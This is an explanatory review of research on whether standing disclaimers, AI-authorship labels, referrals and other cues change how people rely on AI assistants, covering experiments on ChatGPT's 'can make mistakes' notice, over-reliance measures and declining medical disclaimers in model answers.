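# Do users understand the limits of AI assistants, and do disclaimers change what they do?

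## What it takes for a notice to change what someone does

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of what a user types. The answers are often right, but the wrong ones tend to be just as fluent, so a reader who does not know the subject cannot easily tell from the wording which are wrong. Companies therefore tell users about their assistants' limits in several ways.

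The simplest notice is a standing disclaimer, which has fixed wording and appears with every answer, whatever the content. In February 2024, for example, the public chatbot Hugging Chat displayed "Generated content may be inaccurate or false" on its main screen. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, an entry in the company's collection of design examples, recommends the technique but cautions that measures against over-reliance can backfire and that designers should test them on real users.

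Other signals belong to a particular answer. A hedge expresses doubt within the sentence, as in "I'm not sure, but I think the museum closes at five on Sundays." A citation is a link from a claim to a source, such as the government page that lists visa fees. In a refusal, the assistant declines a request, such as finding a stranger's home address. In a referral, it directs the user to other help, such as telling a person with chest pain to call an ambulance. Privacy settings are the last kind of signal, and they include a switch in the account menu that stops the company from training future models on the user's conversations.

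### From the notice to the act

When an AI assistant gives a wrong answer, a standing disclaimer helps only if the user sees it, understands it, believes it applies to this answer and not just to chatbots in general, checks the answer, checks it well enough to find the error, and then decides differently. If four in five of the users who reached each step got past it, only about one in four would complete all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The four-in-five figure is invented to illustrate how modest losses at each step compound.

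The list adapts an older one from the study of product labels. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, describe a model in which a message travels from a source through a channel to a receiver, who must notice it, understand it, reconcile it with existing attitudes and beliefs, and be motivated enough to act. They recommend that a warning contain a signal word such as DANGER, the hazard, the consequences and an instruction, all as specific as possible. A label on a tin of solvent can meet that standard, but a standing disclaimer on a chatbot can't fully meet it, because whoever writes it doesn't know which answer will be wrong. The user has to find the hazard, which is why checking takes up two of the six steps.

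People also don't always go through the steps in order. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) redesigned the page that Google's Chrome browser displays when it cannot confirm that a connection is private. They wanted people to understand the danger, but reported that they had failed. Across 7,537 survey responses, comprehension stayed low for every wording they tried. On a question with two possible answers, 49.2% of those who saw the new text chose correctly, about the same as guessing. Yet in a field experiment, the redesign raised the share of warnings that users heeded from 30.9% to 58.3%. With the new wording in the old layout, the share was only 32.1%. People responded to the new layout, which had a bright blue button for the safe choice and showed the link to the risky one only after an extra click.

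That shortcut works where one choice is nearly always the safe one. It doesn't work with an assistant that is right most of the time, because users would accept its errors if they accepted everything and lose good answers if they rejected everything.

Repetition is a further difficulty, because people respond less to a stimulus the more often they meet it, an effect psychologists call habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people who were looking at security warnings and found that activity in the brain's visual centres fell sharply at only the second exposure. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured the effect on behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an online store that the researchers had secretly built, and saw between four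 and five permission warnings each weekday. They were told to refuse any app that asked for permission to do things such as delete their photos or charge purchases to their credit card. Students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of such apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rate fell only to 76%. A day without warnings partly restored the response, but not enough to stop the decline.

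A disclaimer beneath every answer can appear dozens of times in one sitting without interrupting anyone. Browsers have long shown a similar signal, the small padlock by the web address. In one eye-tracking experiment that Akhawe and Felt review in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), none of 16 participants looked at the padlock while browsing normally. But Wogalter and colleagues point out that a familiar warning can still remind people of what they already know about a hazard, even if they don't consciously notice the warning at first.

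### Scepticism, verification and reliance

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking the answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance means that the answer affects what the person decides. The distinction is useful because each of the three can occur without the others.

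Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice she must give before moving out. The assistant answers one month, but her lease requires two. If she gives one month's notice, taking the answer at face value, she has relied on it without doubting or checking it. If she distrusts chatbots and gives three months instead, she has been sceptical without checking the answer or relying on it. If she doesn't doubt the answer but routinely looks up the lease and follows it, she has verified the answer without being sceptical first. She may also doubt the answer but act on it anyway because she is in a hurry. Or she may check it on a website about another country's housing law, find "one month" there too, and act on the wrong answer with more confidence.

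Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and they note that either can be high when the other is low. A person may trust a system greatly mainly because it agrees with them, and another may have to rely on a system they trust very little.

### Measuring reliance

Two proportions do most of the work:

Over-reliance = wrong answers followed ÷ all wrong answers given

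Under-reliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers given

Reliance is appropriate when over-reliance and under-reliance are both low, meaning that a person follows the assistant when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Both proportions need to be measured, because a person who always rejects the assistant, even when it is right, has an over-reliance score of zero.

People who already agreed with an assistant may look as if they followed its advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the advice. Researchers usually address this by having people answer, see the advice, and then answer again, as in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. They can then measure how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who started out right keep their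 answer despite incorrect advice.

The remedy has a drawback, because in daily life people often turn to an assistant when they have no first answer. In a conversation, it is also harder to tell what counts as following the assistant's advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, ask how to classify a user who accepts the assistant's argument but not its recommendation, or the reverse. In a long exchange, there may be no single moment of decision to record.

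When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice pulled someone:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate towards an adviser's, from 0 if they ignore the advice to 1 if they adopt it outright. Someone who guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, hears 500 km and settles on 450 km has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice.

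The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first guess, because the denominator is zero, so coinciding answers are a problem here too. It also doesn't account for whether the advice was good. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that a group's mean may look like compromise when its members are using a mixture of strategies. The mean would be 0.5 if everyone moved halfway towards the advice, but also if half of them ignored it and half adopted it completely.

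### When more caution means fewer right answers

A warning can make people more careful without helping them. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its user can't tell the good answers from the bad, and accepts 90% of both. She works out the rest herself and gets half of them right, so she ends up with 77 correct answers. If a warning makes her warier and she accepts only 80% of both, she ends up with 74.

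| | Accepts 90% | Accepts 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 64 |
| Right answers rejected, but user gets there alone | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong answers rejected, and user gets it right alone | 1 | 2 |
| **Correct outcomes** | **77** | **74** |

Over-reliance has fallen from 90% to 80%, so an experimenter who measured only that would report a success. But under-reliance has doubled from 10% to 20%, and the assistant gives far more right answers than wrong ones. In general, if she accepts a share *a* of all answers, she gets 50 + 30*a* correct outcomes, so each ten-point drop in acceptance means three fewer correct outcomes. Accepting fewer answers would increase the number of correct outcomes only if she were more accurate working alone than the assistant is.

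With the warning, she takes over 16 of the assistant's mistakes instead of 18, but makes 10 of her own instead of 5. The warning would therefore reduce the total harm only if the assistant's mistakes were more than two and a half times as harmful as hers. That may be true for some medical or legal questions, but someone would have to argue it case by case.

The warned user still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources of loss: relying on the system too much or too little overall, and failing to pick out the cases in which it deserves reliance. If the user could spot every wrong answer, she would accept the 80 right ones, work out the other 20 alone, and finish with 90 correct. The warned user also accepts 80 answers, which matches the assistant's accuracy, but she finishes with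 74. The gap of 16 comes entirely from which 80 answers she accepts. A warning that lowered only her acceptance of wrong answers, from 90% to 80%, would have raised her total from 77 to 78.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Research on browser warnings suggests how much results can depend on the method. In work that Akhawe and Felt review, Sunshine and colleagues asked 409 people online about warnings that a connection might not be secure, and fewer than half said they would continue to the site. When the same team showed 100 people such warnings in a laboratory, between 55% and 100% continued, depending on the browser and the site. Akhawe and Felt collected data on 25.4 million security warnings in everyday use. Firefox users clicked through 33% of the warnings about insecure connections, and Chrome users clicked through 70.2%. The browsers had revised some of their warnings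 between the studies, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but any one of them would be a poor guide to the others.

Surveys work well for measuring what people know when the question has a right answer, as in the Chrome comprehension test. They can also show how common an opinion or a reported habit is. Their evidence about behavior is limited to what people remember doing or intend to do.

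In a rating study, participants score a notice or an answer on qualities such as clarity or trustworthiness. This is an easy way to compare designs, and it shows how people perceive them. However, Wogalter and colleagues report that ratings of a product's hazard, the likelihood of injury and the likelihood of complying with its warning all rise and fall together, so the separate scores may reflect a single overall impression. If so, a high score for "I would comply" is weak evidence that people would actually comply.

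It is hard to show that a notice changed what people did without an experiment that randomly assigns who sees it and records what they do. Experimenters can also plant the errors, so they know which answers are wrong and can calculate over-reliance. But the experimental setting can also affect what people do. In a repeat of the browser study, more than 40% of participants said that being in a laboratory had influenced their choice, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Experiments on AI advice raise similar doubts. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do small online jobs), and that seven simulated the AI.

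Field data record what people did when something of their own was at stake, often in enormous numbers, but seldom show why they did it. Akhawe and Felt concede that someone who clicks past a browser warning may not have read it, or may have correctly judged it a false alarm. Field experiments such as those on Chrome and the app store can establish whether a notice changed behavior, but in the Chrome case the researchers still could not tell real attacks from false alarms. Similarly, an assistant's logs do not mark which answers were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking whether users click on the sources beside an answer, which would detect some attempts to verify it. This would miss a tenant who checks the answer against her paper lease, and would include people who open the right page but misread it.

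## The standing notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes

OpenAI displays a standing disclaimer alongside ChatGPT's answers: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Two teams have tested this wording in randomised experiments, one on medical students and the other on a broad sample of American adults. Neither team found that the notice changed what people concluded, though one result deserves more confidence than the other.

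Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short patient cases, each written to include signs of two diagnoses, and asked them to choose between the two. After choosing, students read feedback under ChatGPT's name that always argued for the other diagnosis, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly chose which students saw the notice displayed prominently with the feedback.

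Students switched in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it. If the groups were the same size and everyone finished, that is about 43 and 44 switches, respectively, out of 279 decisions per group.

### What the trial leaves open

Two nearly identical percentages look like proof that the notice does nothing. With so few switches, though, chance could have hidden a sizeable effect. Kıyak and colleagues express the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of switching are the number of switches divided by the number of times students stayed, which comes to 0.153 ÷ 0.847 ≈ 0.18 without the notice. They estimate that the notice multiplied these odds by 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from 0.46 to 2.59. Multiplying 0.18 by each of these figures, and turning the odds back into a share with the formula share = odds ÷ (1 + odds),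 gives the following:

| | Odds ratio | Share switching with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 0.46 | about 8% |
| Best estimate | 1.09 | about 16% |
| Upper end of the interval | 2.59 | about 32% |

The conversion is rough because the odds ratio comes from a model that allows for some students and some cases being more prone to switching than others. Still, the trial could not rule out that the notice halved or doubled the rate of switching, so the word "fail" in the title is too strong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15.3% to 12%, a trial would need about 1,700 independent decisions in each group. This one had roughly 280 per group, and they were not fully independent because each student made three.

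A larger trial of the same kind would still not answer the main question about disclaimers. Both diagnoses fitted each case, so there was no error to catch, and students could neither over-rely nor under-rely on the advice. A student who stayed with the first diagnosis was no more careful than one who switched. Kıyak and colleagues measured whether students took advice, and a notice that made people better at spotting mistakes could have left that result unchanged.

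One result hints that the notice had an effect. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who had not. This is weak evidence, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 17 if the notice had no effect (p = 0.059). But a written objection is a more direct sign of scepticism than whether a student switched diagnoses, and a count of switches would miss it.

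### Was trust already at its floor?

Kıyak and colleagues think the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further. They call this a behavioural floor. As evidence, they cite the average weight of advice, which was 0.15 in the trial, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking.

The comparison is less reliable than it looks. Students chose between only two diagnoses, so their weight of advice in each case could only be 0 or 1, and the average of 0.15 is the share of cases in which they switched. (Zeros and ones with that average would produce the reported standard deviation of 0.36.) Studies of advice-taking usually ask for numerical estimates, and in those studies someone who always moves 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate would score 0.30. If the same person had to choose between two diagnoses, they might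 never switch, and would score 0 even though they trusted the adviser just as much.

Students might have kept their answers for other reasons. They had just committed to an answer, and the case did contain evidence for it. Presenting the same feedback under a professor's name would help test this. If students still switched only 15% of the time, the low figure would have little to do with ChatGPT. Kıyak and colleagues compared only feedback with and without the notice, so their results cannot separate distrust of ChatGPT from attachment to a reasonable first answer. Many of the students had probably also seen the notice before while using ChatGPT. If so, the trial compared students who had just been reminded with students who hadn't, and habituation would have further weakened the reminder's effect.

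Medical training alone does not minimize reliance on ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician, a publication for practising doctors, describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. All had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for some of them. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly worse on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. These were different people facing different cases, but even after 20 hours of instruction they could have relied on the assistant less.

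### An article that swayed its readers

The floor explanation is less plausible for the other test of the notice, because there the AI's text clearly influenced people. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the view that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. In the first of two experiments, 603 American adults read either this article or an unrelated one about a retiring radio host. The economics article was attributed to either ChatGPT or a human author. One group saw ChatGPT's own notice, word for word, after the article.

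After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics on a scale from 0 to 10. They also rated their general trust in AI-generated information.

People who had read the economics article agreed with the statements more than those who had read about the radio host, whichever byline they saw. The notice did not measurably reduce that influence. Spearing and colleagues calculated that the data were 5.8 times as likely if the notice had no effect on agreement as if it had one, a ratio that statisticians usually call moderate evidence. For the notice's effect on trust, the ratio was 1.6, which is too low to support a firm conclusion.

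Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems reproduce the biases of the text they learn from and sometimes make false claims. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced them just as much. A passage designed to raise trust changed neither trust nor the article's influence.

The second experiment, with 620 new participants, used a more deceptive article. It cited invented experts and statistics, such as a fictitious professor's finding that tax incentives had increased innovation and patent filings by 30%. Some participants read a longer warning about AI beforehand. Others read a 77-word correction afterwards, which contained the main criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading. Another group read both.

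| What accompanied the article | General trust in AI | Influence of the article |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's notice (experiment 1) | No significant change | No significant change |
| 174-word warning about AI (experiment 1) | Lower | No significant change |
| 301-word warning about AI (experiment 2) | Lower | No significant change (p = 0.071) |
| 77-word correction (experiment 2) | No significant change | Lower |
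| Warning and correction (experiment 2) | Lower | No longer detectable |

The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations and the longer warning reduced it by 0.25. The difference between the two was not significant, so these results don't show that corrections work and warnings don't. The clearer result is that combining the two worked better than either alone. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who distrusted the AI still lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with its arguments, and that the correction gave them that knowledge.

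If they are right, better wording won't make a standing disclaimer effective, because the reader still has to find the flaw. A correction is possible only after someone else has found it.

With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect half the size of the correction's. Participants read a finished article in a survey and couldn't ask ChatGPT follow-up questions, and the subject was a contested policy on which some already had views. All the AI-written claims they judged were misleading, so the results also can't show whether any of the warnings would have made people reject accurate information.

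### A label that people noticed and believed

A notice may fail because nobody reads it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) can rule that out for a related signal, a label naming an AI as the author. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some read that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author. All participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

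The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. Support differed by 0.11 points between the group with the AI label and the group with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect even at the most favourable end of that interval. This null result is far more informative than the medical students', whose interval ran from a halving to a doubling.

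In the group with the AI label, 94.6% of participants later said they believed that an AI had written the message. So they had seen, understood and accepted the label, and their opinions still moved just as far. The one exception was that older participants responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points.

However, this kind of label is not a warning, and the phrase "expert AI model" may even have sounded like a recommendation. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, so it isn't obvious that readers should have resisted them. The researchers chose policies that few people have firm views on, which made persuasion easy and should have made it easier to detect any reduction from a label. People with strong convictions might respond differently to a label, but they would also be harder to persuade even without one.

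### What the studies left unmeasured

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to deploy but show the weakest and most mixed effects. That is a fair reading, but it rests on very few experiments, and the review adds no new evidence on ChatGPT's notice. Two of the experiments are Kıyak's and Spearing's tests of that notice. In another, a 400-person comparison by Bo, Wan and Anderson, a disclaimer and two rival measures each reduced over-reliance in some settings but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate.

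The review's larger contribution is to show that researchers have neglected verification and scepticism. All 18 studies in its table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Neither test of ChatGPT's notice recorded whether people checked claims, although half of the notice is an instruction to check. Both tests would have counted someone as unaffected if they looked up a claim, found support for it and kept the same opinion, even though they had followed the notice.

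None of the studies compared high-risk topics with low-risk ones. People might take the notice more seriously beside a drug dosage than beside a film recommendation, but that is a guess. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in cues that point to likely errors than in a standing notice. They cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task.

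The review also describes field studies of assistants offered by organisations as rare. *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, reports an experiment on disclaimers in conditions close to ordinary use. In spring 2024, 199 students on a Canadian university's database course completed an assignment for bonus marks. They answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a chatbot tutor running on OpenAI's GPT-4. For a randomly chosen part of the class, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each response with a reminder of its limitations and a request to be careful about accuracy.

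The question was hard for the tutor, which often explained it poorly, and the average student's score fell after using it. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw reminders and by 0.14 among the others (p = 0.06). Students who saw reminders also made fewer changes to their answers (1.04 against 1.26), but chance could readily explain that difference (p = 0.19). Their messages to the tutor were longer (26 words against 22, p = 0.03), perhaps because they gave more detail or questioned its reasoning more.

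Bo and colleagues say in their discussion that the reminders improved performance. The figures, which come from students with marks at stake, point in that direction but support a more tentative claim. The reminders also differed from ChatGPT's notice in ways that could matter. They were part of the answer, and the tutor worded them afresh each time, in one case asking the student to verify the information for their specific problem. Because the tutor was misleading on this question, anything that made students rely on it less was likely to help. On a question it answered well, the same reminders might have lowered their marks.

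Only the companies can run the decisive experiment on their own products. OpenAI could hide the notice from a random sample of users and compare how often people in each group open a source or ask the assistant to justify an answer. Google's researchers compared browser warnings in everyday use in much the same way.

### When people report their own reactions

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 invented exchanges with a medical chatbot and say whether they would seek a second opinion. Between 50% and 89% said they would for replies with a disclaimer, compared with about 41% to 88% for replies without one. The ranges overlap almost completely, but this does not show that disclaimers are useless, because the researchers did not vary them independently of the advice. Among the replies with a disclaimer, the one most people wanted to double-check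 told a user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous, which was reason enough to be suspicious. The wording of the disclaimers also varied, and the study recorded only what people said they would do.

Some people may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the assistant more because of it, but the evidence is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people, most of them highly educated, about short informational paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI. In written comments, some took the disclaimers on the AI paragraphs as signs of honesty, and one said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. The idea is plausible, since people often find someone who admits a weakness more credible, but a few comments don't show how common the reaction is. Spearing and colleagues measured trust with and without ChatGPT's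 notice and found no significant difference.

The ratings in Todkar's study are more useful as a caution about self-reports. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly). The average was 3.40 when a bold disclaimer followed the paragraph and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The difference between the placements was not significant, so participants reported about as much influence without a disclaimer as with a bold one.

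### The decline of medical disclaimers

Apart from any standing notice, language models write disclaimers into their own answers, especially on medical questions, where a reply may begin by saying that the assistant is not a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that these disclaimers have nearly vanished from newer models. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 models 500 health questions of the kind people type into search engines, repeating each question three times per model.

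| Year of the model | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The years refer to the models, not to when the researchers questioned them, so the table compares older models with newer ones and does not show what users saw each year. Sharma and colleagues also reached the models through the companies' interface for software developers. Their count therefore excludes any fixed notice on a consumer website and does not show whether ChatGPT's own notice became rarer.

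The fall was less steady than it looks from the yearly figures. The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines. Most of the 2024 average comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If the yearly figure is a simple mean, the other eight models averaged little more than 1%. So most developers' models had reached very low rates by 2024, and Google's did so later.

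For medical images such as X-rays, Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in the share of answers with disclaimers, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and to more than a quarter of those about mammograms and skin photographs. Even with the other three 2025 models at or near zero, a simple mean across the four would be about 10%.

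How often studies find disclaimers also depends heavily on what they count as one. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a recommendation to see a doctor did not count. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, used a broader scale, from no disclaimer to urgent advice to seek care. In July 2025, they collected 908 answers from four models to real patients' questions, and 97% of the answers indicated that the person should consult a medical professional.

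Both studies tested xAI's Grok 3. It included no disclaimers by the narrow definition, yet 89% of its answers in the later study explicitly told the patient to see a professional, in some cases urgently. The questions also differed. Reis and colleagues selected patients who described undiagnosed symptoms and wanted advice, which invites a referral. Even so, a model can stop saying that it is not a doctor and still tell nearly every patient to see one. The referral is closer than the disclaimer to what research on product warnings recommends, because it gives the reader a specific thing to do.

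Later studies still found health disclaimers, but not consistently. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of questions about low back pain, 82.8% of answers to written questions contained a health disclaimer. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one every time. For questions with images, the overall rate dropped to 28%, and those two models included none. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) reports that medical disclaimers were frequent but inconsistent, and that they seemed to depend more on changes to the chatbots than on the complaints the researchers described.

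Unlike a standing notice, disclaimers that appear only in some answers could in principle show readers which answers need checking, but they would have to be more common in worse answers. Sharma and colleagues found that models added disclaimers more often for images showing serious conditions, but answers about serious conditions are not necessarily less reliable. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) examined reliability more directly, using ten fictional eye emergencies. For the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, there was almost no linear correlation between how often its answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, so the disclaimer would have given patients almost no indication of which answers were riskier.

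## A disclaimer tested against other ways to reduce over-reliance

Instead of using a disclaimer, a company could try to help users catch more of its assistant's errors by marking the doubtful words in each answer, or by holding back the conclusion so that users have to work it out. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared all three methods with plain advice, in an experiment whose design and analysis they had registered in advance.

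The researchers recruited 400 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated from photographs how many items were in two jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Participants first answered each question on their own, then read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. They could earn a small bonus for a correct answer at either stage. The researchers chose the advice at random from a prepared set. About half the advice on the logic questions was wrong, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

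In one logic question, participants had to work out why cyclists who choose to wear helmets everywhere have fewer collisions, even though making helmets compulsory doesn't reduce collisions overall. The plain advice was to choose option C, that only very careful riders wear helmets voluntarily, with an explanation of why it fitted. The disclaimer group saw the same text followed by a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". In the highlighting group, words had a red background if the model had given them a probability below about 37% while writing, and a pink one if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. Participants learned that the colours meant "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain", but not how the researchers had chosen the words.

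The last group received advice that implied the answer without stating it, such as an argument for option C that never named that option. For the jars, the researchers deleted the final step. A participant might read that the jar held about 461 cubic centimetres and that one chickpea took up about 0.52, and would have to divide to get the advised answer of 887.

### What each version changed

The table covers only cases in which the first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain advice (p < 0.05).

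| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
| Logic: right advice rejected | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Jars: unhelpful advice followed | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45%* |
| Jars: helpful advice rejected | 20% | 26% | 20% | 55% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and implied answers cut over-reliance by about a third. Under-reliance rose in both groups, though chance could explain either rise. The disclaimer reduced over-reliance less, a result on the threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05), but under-reliance did not rise. Bo and colleagues also divided how often people followed right advice by how often they followed wrong advice. This ratio was 1.17 with plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). Neither highlighting nor implied answers improved it significantly.

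The researchers conclude that the disclaimer was the only version to improve appropriate reliance, and only on logic. This finding is fragile because it rests on two questions and one of 36 comparisons, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Correcting for only the three versions they tested would have lowered the significance threshold to about 0.017.

On the jars, implying the answer raised the share of people who didn't follow good advice from 20% to 55%. The paper gives p = 0.17 for this rise, but that is probably a misprint, because a smaller rise, from 9% to 33%, has p < 0.001 when any movement towards the advice counts as following it. Bo and colleagues suggest that people who were content with their own estimate didn't think the sum worth doing. Highlighting had a subtler effect. It reduced the share of people who adopted helpful advice almost exactly, from 47% to 30%.

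No version significantly changed accuracy. Across all the groups, participants got 36.0% of the logic questions right on their own and 46.1% after the advice. They would have got 62.1% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. Their estimates for the jars were off by an average of 46% before the advice and 47% after it.

The disclaimer added little reading time. Highlighting slowed people down, and with implied answers they spent nearly twice as long on the jar advice as on their first attempt. People rated all three versions less helpful than plain advice and rated the highlighted advice less accurate.

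On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one, most clearly in the highlighting group. In the disclaimer group, people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. On the jar task, only the group with implied answers gained more confidence after right decisions than after wrong ones.

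### When rejecting bad advice doesn't help

Rejecting a wrong answer improves a decision only if the person has a better answer. Since participants working alone got only 36% of the logic questions right, many of those who rejected wrong advice kept a wrong answer of their own. Bo and colleagues count these rejections as appropriate, because the advice would not have helped either. Such rejections lower over-reliance but don't change the score.

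A rough calculation from their figures shows how the effects can cancel out. Take 200 disagreements, half over right advice and half over wrong advice, and suppose that 40% of the people who received wrong advice had started with the right answer. With plain advice, 66 people would accept right advice and about 18 would keep their own right answer, for a total of 84 correct. With implied answers, 58 would accept right advice and 25 would keep their own right answer, for a total of 83. Over-reliance would fall by 19 percentage points, but the number of correct answers would barely change. The same calculation gives 77 correct answers for highlighting and 93 for the disclaimer, although the experiment was too small to establish any of these differences.

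The balance also depends on how often the advice is wrong, and most users of an assistant would encounter wrong advice far less than half the time. If the advice were right in 90 of every 100 disagreements, about 61 people would be correct with plain advice and about 55 with implied answers.

The experiment could not test the disclaimer's main instruction, which was to verify the information, because the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources. Any effect must have come from general wariness or a second look at the reasoning.

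### Answering first, or waiting

Everyone in the experiment, including the group with plain advice, had to commit to an answer before seeing GPT-4o's suggestion. Older research treats that step as itself a remedy for over-reliance. It is a cognitive forcing function, meaning it interrupts a quick judgment and makes the person think. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

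In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps before ChatGPT existed. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of its suggestions it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs made people answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

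When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

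Overall, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing designs. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, those figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the suggestion was right. As with the implied answers, people resisted bad suggestions better but made less use of good ones.

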